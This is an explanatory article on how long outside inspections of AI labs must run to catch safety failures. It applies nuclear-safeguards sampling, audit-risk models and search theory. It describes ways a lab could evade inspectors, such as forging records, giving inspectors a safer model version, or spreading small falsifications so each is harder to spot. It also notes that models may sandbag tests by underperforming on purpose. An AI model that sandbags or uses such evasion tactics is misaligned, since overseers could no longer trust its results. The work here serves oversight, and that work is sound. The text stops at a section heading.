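# How much inspection time it takes to detect a safety failure inside an AI lab

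## What inspectors look for in an AI lab and how detection is measured

A frontier AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Outside bodies have begun to inspect these companies by testing models, reading internal records, interviewing staff and reporting on whether the safety work matches the company's claims. Here, "inspection" means any such outside examination, including those called audits, assessments or evaluations. The chance that an inspection finds a given safety failure depends on its time, staff and access, all of which are limited. Nobody has published a measured detection rate for inspections of whole AI labs, so any estimate has to rest on stated assumptions and on experience from older kinds of inspection, such as financial auditing, bank supervision and nuclear safeguards.

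### From training run to release

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a training run adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training data well. The run uses thousands of specialised chips and usually takes weeks or months. During the run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash or compare versions. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour. People or software score its answers, and training uses these scores, called rewards, to adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

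Safety testing often overlaps with this later training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes two stages of testing. Staff first run a capability assessment to check whether the model can do something dangerous enough to cross a set threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it can, they add safeguards and run a mitigation assessment to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lab's own employees may already be using the model by then. Public release comes last, and some models are never released publicly.

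Each step leaves records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, catalogue the kinds that a company might open to an auditor. Sorted by step, the main ones are these:

| Step | Records | What an inspector can check with them |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Data summaries, training settings, logs of computing time | Whether the declared training matches the work the chips did |
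| Checkpoints | Checkpoint histories, family trees of model versions | Which version came from which, and when |
| Safety tests | Prompts, scoring rules, logs of the model's answers, results | Whether a test ran, on which version, with what outcome |
| Internal use | System logs, monitoring dashboards, incident reports | How staff used the model before release, and what went wrong |
| Public release | Approval emails, decision logs, board minutes, published system cards | Who approved the release and what they knew |

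A lab usually has many versions of its models, including checkpoints, research versions, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an inspector can reach a correct verdict on the flagship product while a riskier system sits elsewhere in the company. Even identical weights behave differently once someone adds a new tool or loosens a filter. For almost every record in the table, it therefore matters which version was inspected.

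### Three failures

A hidden capability is a dangerous ability that a model has but does not show in ordinary tests. Suppose a model does badly on a standard set of hacking problems, so the lab reports a low risk. Another team then gives the same model better tools and a week of extra training, and it breaks into a realistic company network. The extra work that reveals the ability is called elicitation.

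A skipped evaluation is a required safety test that the lab did not run, ran late, or ran on a different version of the model. For example, a lab's policy requires a biology test before every release. The staff test the 1 March checkpoint, train the model for three more weeks, and release the later version based on the earlier result.

An undisclosed training change is a change to a model's data, rewards, compute or weights that nobody told the inspector about. For example, an inspector might receive a full description of the training in April, and engineers might later add a reward for finishing tasks quickly without updating the description.

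The evidence for these failures lies in different places. A skipped evaluation shows up as a gap or a wrong version number in a list that the inspector can, in principle, read in full. An undisclosed change shows up as a mismatch between the lab's description and what it ran on its chips. A hidden capability may have left no record because nobody at the lab knows about it, in which case the inspector has to examine the model itself.

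### Accident, negligence and concealment

How an inspector can detect a failure depends as much on its cause as on its kind. In the biology test example, if a script pointed at the wrong checkpoint by accident, the records are accurate, but the test log and the release log show different version numbers. If the team was late and put off the test, there is no test log, though there may be an email promising to run the test after launch. If somebody made up a result to conceal that the test never took place, the records agree with each other, and the inspector needs a source outside them, such as the computing logs, a candid employee or a fresh run of the test.

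This is why Brundage and colleagues expect audits with modest time and access to catch some errors but to be much less likely to catch intentional deception. In the shortest audits they describe, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value.

Nuclear inspectors have thought about concealment for longer than anyone in AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) lists ways to hide a diversion, including falsifying records, substituting dummy items, borrowing material from another site while the inspectors are present, and obstructing access. In an AI lab, the equivalent of a dummy item would be a safer version of the model, set up for the inspector to test.

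The glossary also distinguishes two ways of hiding a loss in the accounts, and the distinction applies well to AI labs. In the first, the operator removes material and leaves the books unchanged. The books are then false, and only an independent measurement of the containers will expose them. In the second, the operator openly records the missing amount as "material unaccounted for" and relies on poor measurement to make it look innocent. Similarly, a lab whose accounts routinely leave 5 percent of chip time unexplained could hide a training run that uses 2 percent without forging any documents.

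Unlike plutonium, a model may hide its capabilities by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A lab can then give the inspector a misleading result even if its staff are entirely honest.

### An example lab

The figures for the example lab are invented. It releases 12 models a year, and its policy requires 8 safety tests for each release, or 96 in all. Its engineers log 400 training changes a year. It stores the record of its one main training run in 10,000 segments, each covering a short stretch of the training. The amount of material to search therefore depends on where a failure sits, and could be 96 tests, 400 changes or 10,000 segments. Failures can also sit in hidden capabilities, which can't be counted because nobody can list everything a model might be able to do.

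### The measures

Detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds a failure of a stated kind and size, if the failure exists. The miss probability, written β, is one minus that. An inspection with a detection probability of 0.9 has a β of 0.1, so it would miss one such failure in ten.

An inspector who flags everything misses no failures, so a measure of detection also needs the false alarm probability, written α, which is the chance of reporting a failure where none exists. The IAEA generally keeps α small, around 1 percent, because somebody has to investigate every discrepancy. At the example lab, an inspector who reviews all 400 training changes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound ones produces about four false alarms. At 10 percent there are about forty, and if each takes two working days to clear, they take up sixteen weeks of one inspector's time. False alarms can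 also occur in AI testing, because an inspector's score can differ from the lab's even when the lab reported its score accurately. The Frontier Model Forum notes that faithfully rerunning a test requires a nearly identical model version and the original prompts and scoring rules, and that models vary from one run to the next anyway.

Time to detection is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery. It differs from the IAEA's "detection time", which is the time available for detection before someone who has diverted nuclear material could complete the next steps towards a weapon. Both matter because an inspector can find a failure too late to prevent harm. If a skipped evaluation becomes dangerous when the model is released to the public, the time available ends on release day, and an inspector who discovers the omission a month later is too late to prevent the danger.

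Inspection effort can be measured in person-weeks, each equal to one inspector working full time for one week. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven calendar weeks at the developer Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its team's combined hours equaled about 2.5 full-time posts, so the work took roughly 27 person-weeks. METR was estimating how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not looking for a concealed failure, so this figure indicates the scale of a current high-access inspection but not its detection rate.

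The number of calendar weeks an inspection lasts affects what inspectors can see, even when the person-weeks are the same. Ten inspectors for one week and one inspector for ten weeks both make ten person-weeks, and the large team may well read as many documents. But the example lab releases a model every four weeks or so, so the lone inspector will be there for two or three releases and can watch how staff decide on them, while the team will probably see one at most. For the same reason, the IAEA counts calendar days in the field, including travel and rest, separately from person-days of inspection, which it uses to cap the effort at each site. A reactor's cap is 50 person-days a year.

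### Access, examination, recognition

An inspector finds a failure only if three conditions are met in turn. The evidence must lie within the inspector's access, meaning the share and kind of the lab's models, records, systems and staff that the inspector may examine. The inspector must then examine the item that contains the evidence, and must recognise the fault on seeing it. The 'recognition rate', written q, is the chance that an inspector who sees the fault recognises it. The IAEA calculates its detection probability from the last two conditions, which it calls selection and identification, and handles access separately through legal agreements that fix where inspectors may go. AI labs have no such settled agreements, so the calculation here should include access.

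Suppose there is one faulty item. The chance that it lies within access is 0.8. If it does, the chance that the inspector gets to it is 0.5, and an inspector who gets to it recognises the fault with probability 0.6. Then:

detection probability = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The three numbers multiply to a detection probability of 0.24, so this inspection misses the failure about three times in four (β = 0.76). More weeks mainly raise the middle number. If the inspector stays long enough to examine every accessible item, that number reaches 1 and the detection probability reaches 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Beyond that point, extra weeks help only if the inspector uses them to improve recognition by examining each item more closely, or to negotiate more access.

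METR's work at Anthropic shows that the outer two numbers matter in practice. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted as open to several plausible interpretations, with researchers on both sides unsure what to make of it. An inspector can therefore have the right document and still miss the failure in it. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the company's report. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

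A clean result is also weaker evidence that a failure is absent when the detection probability is low. If there was a 20 percent chance before the inspection that the lab had the failure, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 16 percent with a detection probability of 0.24, and to about 2 percent with a detection probability of 0.9, assuming no false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning. Finding nothing is still some evidence of absence, and its strength depends on the detection probability.

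### Why "how long?" has no single answer

The inspection time needed depends on which failure the inspector is looking for. If each item takes half a working day, a figure chosen only to show the scale, checking all 96 tests at the example lab takes about 10 person-weeks. Checking all 400 training changes takes 40 person-weeks, and checking all 10,000 segments takes 1,000, or about twenty years of one person's work. An effort the size of METR's would be enough to check all the tests nearly three times, but less than 3 percent of the segments.

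Inspection time also depends on the size of the failure. One missing test among 96 is harder to find than thirty, and a training change that affects a single segment is harder to find than one that affects half of them. For a hidden capability, size means roughly how much elicitation it takes before the ability appears. The time also depends on the inspectors' access and on the miss probability that the people relying on the inspection will accept. These last two can conflict. With the access and recognition figures above, β cannot fall below 0.52, so no length of inspection will satisfy a client who insists on 0.1.

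Nuclear safeguards faced the same problem in the 1970s. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the IAEA's advisers found four terms in its objective that needed numbers before anyone could plan inspections: the significant quantity of material, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. They proposed values in 1977 as provisional guidelines. The significant quantity for plutonium is now 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. AI inspection has no agreed equivalent, and one will be hard to settle on because a small change to a model's rewards may do more harm than a large change to its data. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are not yet standards even for what information evaluators working inside a company should see.

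There are four competing views on what should determine the length of an inspection. The statistical view bases it on the number of items an inspector must sample to bring β down to an acceptable level. The second view bases it on risk, with more time where a failure is more likely or would do more harm. This is close to the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which run from a few weeks of limited access to continuous verification. The third view is that surprise matters more than length, since a lab that knows the date can prepare for it. The fourth is that inspectors should work inside the lab with the access of its staff instead of making visits of any length, as a METR team has begun to do under the arrangement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

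## The view that inspection time is a sample-size calculation

Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors rarely check every item on a list. They examine a random sample and draw a conclusion about the whole list. They calculate the sample size in advance from the smallest failure the inspection has to catch and the miss probability β that the people relying on the inspection will accept. Multiplying the sample size by the time it takes to examine one item gives the inspection time.

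This approach is appealing for an AI lab because the inspector doesn't need to trust the lab or have a theory of where the failure is. If records are drawn at random, a lab that knows the method but not which records will be drawn has no safe place to put a false one. A clean result also supports a specific conclusion, for example that if five or more records had been false, the inspector would have had at least a 95 percent chance of drawing one. Inspectors who go straight to the suspicious items can't reach that kind of conclusion. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for checking shipments of fruit, timber and other plant goods, allows targeted searches when the only aim is to find a pest, but it doesn't allow inspectors to use them to state probabilities about the rest of the shipment.

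### The chance of drawing no faulty item

Suppose a list has N records, d of them false, and an inspector reads n records chosen at random. The inspector misses the problem if all d false records are among the N − n unread ones. For the first false record, the chance of this is (N − n)/N. That record then takes up one of the unread places, so the chance for the second is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on:

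miss probability = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … (d factors in all)

When d is small compared with the number of unread records, the factors are nearly equal. Replacing each of them with the first gives

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

and solving for n gives the formula that the IAEA uses to plan its samples:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up to a whole number

The example lab logs 400 training changes a year. Suppose that 5 of the records are false and that β is 0.05. The fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.549, so n is 400 × 0.451, which rounds up to 181 records. If checking each record against the underlying logs takes two hours (less than the half-day allowed earlier for an item of any kind), checking all 181 takes 362 hours, or about 9 person-weeks. If 20 records were false, the inspector would need to check only 56, which would take less than 3 person-weeks. If only one were false, the inspector would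 need to check 380, which would take 19 person-weeks.

The table gives the number of records to read for other targets. The first three rows are the IAEA's standard levels, which it calls low, medium and high.

| Detection probability | 1 false record in 400 | 5 false records | 20 false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (low) | 80 | 18 | 5 |
| 50 percent (medium) | 200 | 52 | 14 |
| 90 percent (high) | 360 | 148 | 44 |
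| 95 percent | 380 | 181 | 56 |

The approximation gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, because every factor after the first is slightly smaller than the first. For 5 false records the exact calculation gives 180 instead of 181, and for 20 it gives 55 instead of 56. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, checked the formula for the IAEA and found that the exact method saves at most three samples in any case relevant to safeguards. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) gives a closer approximation, equivalent to replacing N with N − (d − 1)/2, which yields the exact answer in both of these examples. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, showed that some other approximations in use can leave a nuclear auditor with too small a sample. A computer can do the exact calculation instantly,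 so the approximation is no reason to reject the method.

The sample size depends much more on whether the smallest failure to be detected is a share of the list or a fixed number of items. In the International Plant Protection Convention's tables, an inspector who wants a 95 percent chance of catching a 5 percent infestation needs 55 units from a shipment of 400 and only 59 from a shipment of 10,000. Similarly, an inspector looking for false records that make up 5 percent of a lab's training changes would need hardly any more time for 10,000 changes than for 400. To have the same chance of catching a false record when there are only five, the inspector would need to sample 181 of the 400 changes or 4,508 of the 10,000.

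The same arithmetic is an argument against simple rules such as "read a tenth of the records". If 5 percent of the records are false, following that rule gives about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of them at the example lab, but only about a 42 percent chance at a smaller lab with 100 changes.

### How the IAEA chooses its numbers

The IAEA calculates d, the number of items somebody would have to empty, by dividing its significant quantity (8 kilograms for plutonium) by the content of one item. In one example from the IAEA manual, a fuel plant holds 360 containers of powder with 0.375 kilograms of plutonium in each. Somebody would have to empty about 21 containers to remove 8 kilograms, and the inspector has to check 48 at β = 0.05. In another example, a plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium in each. To detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms, or 75 items, the inspector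 checks 470 items, about 4 percent of the stock.

These workloads depend heavily on the chosen quantity. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. If the goal in the plutonium example fell from 8 kilograms to 1, the 48 checks would become 243. The 9 person-weeks at the example lab depend just as heavily on the figure of five false records, which is invented and can't be improved by statistics.

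The IAEA's timeliness goals determine how often inspectors repeat the work. They reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, which the IAEA puts at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The goals are to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards* objects that a month is too long for material that takes days to convert. It adds that tight resources and resistance from member countries make inspections less frequent than the goals require.

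FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 the IAEA fully met its quantity goal at 88 percent, and its timeliness goal at 85 percent, of 276 facilities with material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment. These percentages reflect planned inspection work that was completed, not diversions caught. Even with legal rights of access and a settled formula, the agency did not complete the planned work at some sites.

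Sampling more often need not mean much more reading. At the example lab, an inspector could read 46 of each quarter's 100 training changes, or 184 a year instead of 181. The chance of catching five false records stays above 95 percent whether they all fall in one quarter or are scattered through the year, and the inspector finds them months sooner. The IAEA manual proves a similar result for groups of items in a nuclear plant. If the inspector takes the prescribed sample from every group, an evader gains nothing by dividing the missing material among them. The manual also treats inspection as a game in which the evader picks the items to falsify and the inspector picks the sample sizes. The inspector's best choice is almost the same as the formula's (479 items instead of 470 in the uranium example), so the method still works against an opponent who has studied it.

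### Reading a false record without seeing the fault

All of these figures assume a recognition rate, q, of 1. If q is lower, each false record then has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and a chance of q of giving itself away if it is, so the detection probability becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − qn/N)^d

With q at 0.6, reading 181 records gives about a 79 percent chance of detection, down from 95 percent. Restoring the 95 percent chance takes 301 records, or 15 person-weeks. If only one record is false, no sample is large enough to reach 95 percent, because an inspector who spends 20 person-weeks reading all 400 records still has only a 60 percent chance of finding it.

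Plant inspectors allow for missed infestations when they plan their samples. The International Plant Protection Convention warns against assuming that an inspector will spot every infested unit, since some pests are hard to see, some infected plants show no symptoms yet, and people make mistakes. When inspectors recognise only half of the infested units, the Convention's sample size for detecting a 5 percent infestation in a large, well-mixed shipment rises from 59 units to 119.

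An inspector's chance of recognising a falsehood also depends on its size, which the evader can choose. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain that inspectors flag an item when its measured content falls more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. If the instrument's standard deviation is 5 percent, an inspector who measures an item missing 15 percent of its contents has an even chance of flagging it. The evader can therefore take a lot from a few items, which the inspector is less likely to select, or a little from many items, where each removal is harder to recognise. Bevill and colleagues calculate the detection probability for a range of such choices and report the lowest.

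A lab could do the same with its records. It could replace five invented entries, each with a recognition rate of 0.6, with twenty entries that each slightly understate a change and have a recognition rate of 0.1. An inspector who checks the same 181 records would then find at least one false entry about 60 percent of the time, down from 79 percent, even though the lab has falsified four times as many.

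The IAEA combines quick checks on many items with precise checks on a few. In a realistic but invented example from Bevill and colleagues, inspectors measure 14 of 700 uranium cylinders with an instrument whose standard deviation is 15 percent, 10 with one at 10 percent, and 5 with one at 0.5 percent. At an AI lab, the inspector might compare most of the sampled records with the logs and spend a day or more on each of a few records, reconstructing what the engineers actually changed.

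Imperfect recognition also weakens the result that an evader gains nothing by spreading the loss, because that result assumed inspectors spot every falsified item they check. In a plutonium example with imperfect instruments and some large items, Bevill and colleagues found that an evader who took everything from one group had at least a 90.8 percent chance of being detected. Spreading the theft over several groups lowered that to 84.6 percent. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* tested another common assumption, that the evader takes the same amount from every falsified item, and found that checks for partial losses performed in complicated ways. Both studies concern measurements of metal and powder, where inspectors know their instruments' error rates, and nobody has comparable figures for people reading training records.

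### Shared blind spots and clustered faults

The formula with q assumes that an inspector has an independent chance of noticing the problem in each false record. That may be wrong at an AI lab. Suppose all five false records describe a change to the reward in the same misleading way. An inspector will then either recognize the problem in every false record they read or miss it in all of them. If the chance of recognizing it is 0.6, and a sample of 181 records has a 0.95 chance of including at least one false record, the detection probability is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 percent, instead of the 79 percent the formula gives. Reading all 400 records raises it only to 60 percent, however many of them are false.

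In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann start by assuming that errors in nuclear measurements are shared, and describe independent errors as the less conservative case. According to the IAEA's glossary, repeating a measurement cannot reduce a systematic error. A second inspector with the same training and checklist may therefore add little, while one who reruns the code or interviews the engineers might catch what the first could not.

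Clustering can also lower the chance of detection. False records at a lab are likely to sit together, because they come from one team, one project or one bad week. This makes no difference if the inspector draws records one at a time from the whole list, but it matters if the inspector reads them in batches. Batches are quicker, since records from one project share a background that the inspector has to learn only once. Suppose the 400 records sit in 40 project folders of 10, and the inspector reads 18 whole folders, or 180 records. If the five false records are in five different folders, the chance of opening at least one of them is 96 percent. If all five are in the same folder, the chance is 18 in 40, or 45 percent. The shared blind spot lowers that to 27 percent, for about the same 9 person-weeks that were first calculated to give a 95 percent chance.

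The International Plant Protection Convention considers clustering to have little effect on most plant inspections. There is less reason to expect a small effect at a lab, where one decision by a manager could account for every false record.

### Searching without a list

Some evidence can't be listed in advance. An inspector looking for signs that managers overruled a safety team may have to go through emails, chat channels, dashboards and interviews without knowing how many places there are to look. Model testing is similarly difficult because a long run of harmless answers covers only a few of the prompts somebody might try.

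*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) traces the mathematics for this kind of search to the Second World War, when the US Navy's anti-submarine research group needed an efficient way to find hostile submarines and the mathematician B. O. Koopman worked out much of the theory. The US Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) adapts it for rescue work. Rescuers separate the chance that the survivors are inside the search area from the chance of finding them if they are. In an AI inspection, the chance that survivors are inside the search area corresponds to the chance that the evidence lies within the inspector's access, written a.

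In the simplest model, called random search, a failure that is still hidden has the same small chance of turning up in every hour of work. If λ is the rate of finds per person-week, the chance that the failure is still hidden after t person-weeks is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The detection probability is therefore

P(t) = a(1 − e^(−λt))

If a is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, the detection probability is 51 percent after 10 person-weeks, 69 percent after 20 and 76 percent after 30. Each extra week adds less than the one before, and the probability never exceeds the 80 percent that access allows.

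The curve also shows the benefit of working from a list. If one of 400 records is false, an inspector who works through the list at 20 records a week is certain to find it by the end of week 20, given full access and perfect recognition. One who picks records haphazardly, without noting which are done, rereads some of them and has only a 63 percent chance of finding it in that time. The U.S. Coast Guard also observes that an organised search pattern is more likely to succeed than a random one. Random search is therefore a fairly cautious model of a methodical inspector, but not if the lab is moving the evidence.

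An inspector who notices something odd still has to determine whether it is a safety failure. The Coast Guard guide gives the example of the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar picks up ships as well as icebergs, so the operators have to work out each object's course and speed to tell them apart. Most of the oddities in an AI lab's logs will likewise not be safety failures, and the time spent ruling them out lowers λ.

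Nobody knows λ for an AI lab, which limits the curve's use in planning an inspection. METR's work at Anthropic took 27 person-weeks. With a at 0.8, a search of that size for a concealed failure would succeed 33 percent of the time if λ were 0.02, 75 percent if it were 0.1, and 80 percent if it were 0.3. One way to measure λ would be to plant known faults in a lab's records and time how long inspectors take to find them.

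### Uneven and incomplete records

The main objection to the sample-size view is that it assumes the records are interchangeable and the list of them is complete. Both assumptions are probably wrong for an AI lab, because some changes can do far more harm than others and an engineer who wants to hide a change may not log it.

Samplers have a good reply to the first point. They can stratify, which means dividing the list into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately. Suppose 40 of the 400 training changes affect rewards, and a single false record among them would be serious. The inspector can read all 40, then sample the other 360 with the original target of catching at least one false record if there are five. That takes 163 more records, for a total of 203 instead of the original 181. The inspector spends about one extra person-week and is certain to read every reward change.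 The International Plant Protection Convention advises that stratified sampling almost always improves detection where it is feasible.

Missing records are harder to deal with. If three of the five false changes never reached the log, only two remain for the inspector to draw, and the detection probability for 181 records drops from 95 to 70 percent. Reading all 400 would not reveal the other three. The IAEA faced this problem with states' declarations of nuclear material, and in 1993 it began a programme to improve its checks on whether they were complete as well as correct. That led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors access to more places to look for undeclared material and activities.

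The samplers reply that the list should come from a source that the people under inspection do not write. At an AI lab, this could be the log that the computing cluster produces automatically whenever a training job starts. The inspector would then ask for the change record for each job, and a job with no record would be a finding. Rerunning parts of the training could test whether the log matches the work. This method works well against careless record-keeping, and against concealment by a team that does not control the cluster. It is weaker if the same engineers can edit both sets of records, or if the lab rents chips that the log does not cover, because a sample from the list cannot show how much is missing from it.

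Stratifying also involves a judgement that the basic formula leaves out, about which failures would do the most harm. An inspector who reads every reward change and fewer than half of the rest has already made that judgement. A sampling standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), goes further by letting auditors set a low, middle or high level of trust based on what they already know, with smaller samples where trust is higher. To use it at an AI lab, someone would have to decide how much to trust the lab.

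## The view that inspection time should follow the risk

Financial auditors decide how far to trust a company before they decide how many of its records to read. They spend most of their time on accounts that are likely to contain a serious error the company's own checks missed. On this view, a lab with careful engineers and strong internal review needs a shorter inspection than a lab with neither.

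IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the Irish regulator's edition of an international standard, directs auditors to put more effort where they most expect errors and less elsewhere. The reason is that readers of accounts want an opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Under the standard, however, an auditor may not skip a check just because it is slow or expensive if no other check can replace it. Rerunning a dangerous-capability test at an AI lab may be such a check.

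### The audit-risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a serious misstatement. Auditors split it into three factors. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent a misstatement, or to catch and correct it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own work misses a misstatement that exists, so it is the miss probability β under another name. The audit-risk model multiplies the three:

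audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For the training-change records at the example lab, inherent risk depends on such things as deadline pressure and how many entries engineers type by hand. If a second engineer has to approve every record, control risk is the chance that this reviewer lets false ones through. Both risks belong to the lab, and the inspector can only estimate them. Detection risk is the one the inspector can change, by reading more records or fewer. The highest detection risk the inspector can accept is therefore

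detection risk = audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk)

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, defines the factors in much the same way in *AS 1101*. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, multiplies them and cautions that the model leaves out some of what determines each factor. IAASA makes using any such model optional and describes risk assessment as professional judgement, not precise measurement.

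The model leaves out false alarms. IAASA considers these usually insignificant in a financial audit, but at an AI lab they can take up weeks of an inspector's time.

### Materiality and assurance

Auditors look only for misstatements that are material, meaning they could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A misstatement can be material because of its size, its nature or both. By analogy, a failure at an AI lab is material if knowing about it would change whether a regulator, an insurer or the lab's own board accepts a release. In the running example, the threshold is five false records out of 400, but a single false record could be material because of its nature, for instance if it hid a reward for deceiving users.

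Small failures can also matter in combination. The PCAOB tells auditors to set a lower threshold for each account, called tolerable misstatement, so that errors in several accounts don't add up to a material amount. An inspector who would tolerate four false training records, or four skipped tests, should ask whether the lab could safely have both.

A full financial audit provides 'reasonable assurance', which is high but not absolute. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk to an acceptably low level. IAASA gives no number for that risk, and the PCAOB uses 5 percent in its illustration. 'Limited assurance' involves less work and a weaker conclusion, usually that the auditor found nothing to suggest a problem. An inspector who places no trust in the lab needs to read 111 of the 400 records to reduce audit risk to 20 percent, 181 to reduce it to 5 percent, and 241 to reduce it to 1 percent.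 The harm a failure could do affects this workload because it influences how much audit risk people will accept and how large a failure must be to count as material.

### How trust shortens the work

The table applies the model to the 400 records, 5 of which are false, with an audit risk of 5 percent. The sample-size formula converts each detection risk into a number of records, and each record takes two hours.

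| Judgement about the lab | Inherent risk | Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Records to read | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust in the lab or its controls | 1 | 1 | 5 percent | 181 | 9.1 |
| Controls work half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 10 percent | 148 | 7.4 |
| Errors less likely, controls strong | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 percent | 52 | 2.6 |
| Errors unlikely, controls strong | 0.25 | 0.2 | 100 percent | 0 | 0 |

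Two judgements reduce the number of records the inspector has to check from 181 to 52, a cut of 71 percent. Slightly more favourable judgements reduce it to zero. The PCAOB's table includes cases like this, in which the other factors already bring the risk below 5 percent, with a note that the detailed test may not be necessary.

This approach leaves the inspector no margin for error in these judgements. An inspector who reads 52 records at a lab that deserved no trust has an audit risk of 50 percent, ten times the target. If the inherent risk of 0.5 is right but the control risk is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the audit risk triples to 15 percent.

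Under the PCAOB's definition, the control risk of 0.5 in the second row means that the controls would prevent or detect a material misstatement about half the time. Here, the material misstatement is the whole set of five false records. A reviewer who instead has a separate 50 percent chance of catching each record will usually miss two or three. If two remain, an inspector who reads 148 records has only a 60 percent chance of finding at least one of them. That matters only if two false records are material.

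An inspector can also reduce the reading without relying more on trust. The PCAOB's full version of the model splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons miss the problem and the risk that detailed tests miss it. At a lab, a broad comparison might compare total chip time with the sum of all declared training jobs. If the controls work half the time and this comparison would miss the problem 30 percent of the time, the detailed test can be allowed to miss it a third of the time. The inspector then needs to read 79 records, which takes about 4 person-weeks.

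### Trust has to be earned with evidence

Auditors may not assume that controls work. Under *AS 1101*, an auditor who wants to rate control risk below the maximum needs evidence from testing the controls, which also takes time. In one example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks 60 items, finds no departures from the required procedure, and concludes that the true rate of departures is probably no more than 5 percent.

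At the example lab, checking 60 approvals at two hours each would take 3 person-weeks. If the result justified lowering control risk from 1 to 0.5, the inspector would have 33 fewer records to check. That would save less than 2 person-weeks, so the test would take more time than it saved. The PCAOB allows auditors to use one sample for both purposes, which solves part of this problem because the inspector can check the approval and the underlying change together.

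A test of this kind also cannot establish a control risk of 0.5. It can show that the second engineer signed every record after opening the relevant files, but not how often that engineer would notice a false one. To measure that, somebody would have to add known false records to the approval queue and count how many the engineer approved.

In this model, the 5 percent target is the chance, as judged before the inspection, that false records arise, get past the controls and escape the inspector. It isn't the chance that a lab with a clean report has false records. With a control risk of 0.5 and an inherent risk of 1, the chance before the inspection that the lab has false records is 50 percent. If it does, an inspector who reads 148 records will miss them one time in ten. So out of 100 such inspections, about 55 come back clean, and false records remain in 5 of those, or 9 percent. At an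 inherent risk of 0.5 and a control risk of 0.2, that share is about 5 percent, but nearly all of the assurance comes from the initial judgement rather than the reading.

### Risks that rise together

The PCAOB calls the factors in its table independent risks, but at an AI lab they probably aren't independent. A manager who pushes engineers to cut corners may also push reviewers to approve quickly and give the inspector a misleading account, which raises all three risks at once.

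Multiplying average risks can greatly understate the audit risk when the same labs score high on every risk. If half of all labs are careful, their inherent, control and detection risks might each be 0.1, while the careless half have risks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. An inspector who doesn't know which kind of lab they are inspecting might multiply the averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 and get 5 percent. The true audit risk is the average of the two groups' products, about 12 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the careless labs.

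Defenders of the model can reply that multiplying the risks always gives the correct answer if each risk is conditional on the ones before it. Control risk should then be the chance that controls fail at labs where somebody has made false records, and detection risk should be the chance that the inspector also fails at labs where the controls have failed. The PCAOB defines its risks for the auditor's tests this way. In the example, control risk among the labs with false records is 0.82 rather than 0.5, and using it with the matching detection risk of 0.30 gives the correct 12 percent.

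The reply's mathematics is correct, but it depends on a number that inspectors can't easily get. Inspectors see how a lab's controls work on ordinary days, when most records are honest, but the model requires an estimate of how the controls work when somebody is under pressure to falsify a record.

### No failure rates to start from

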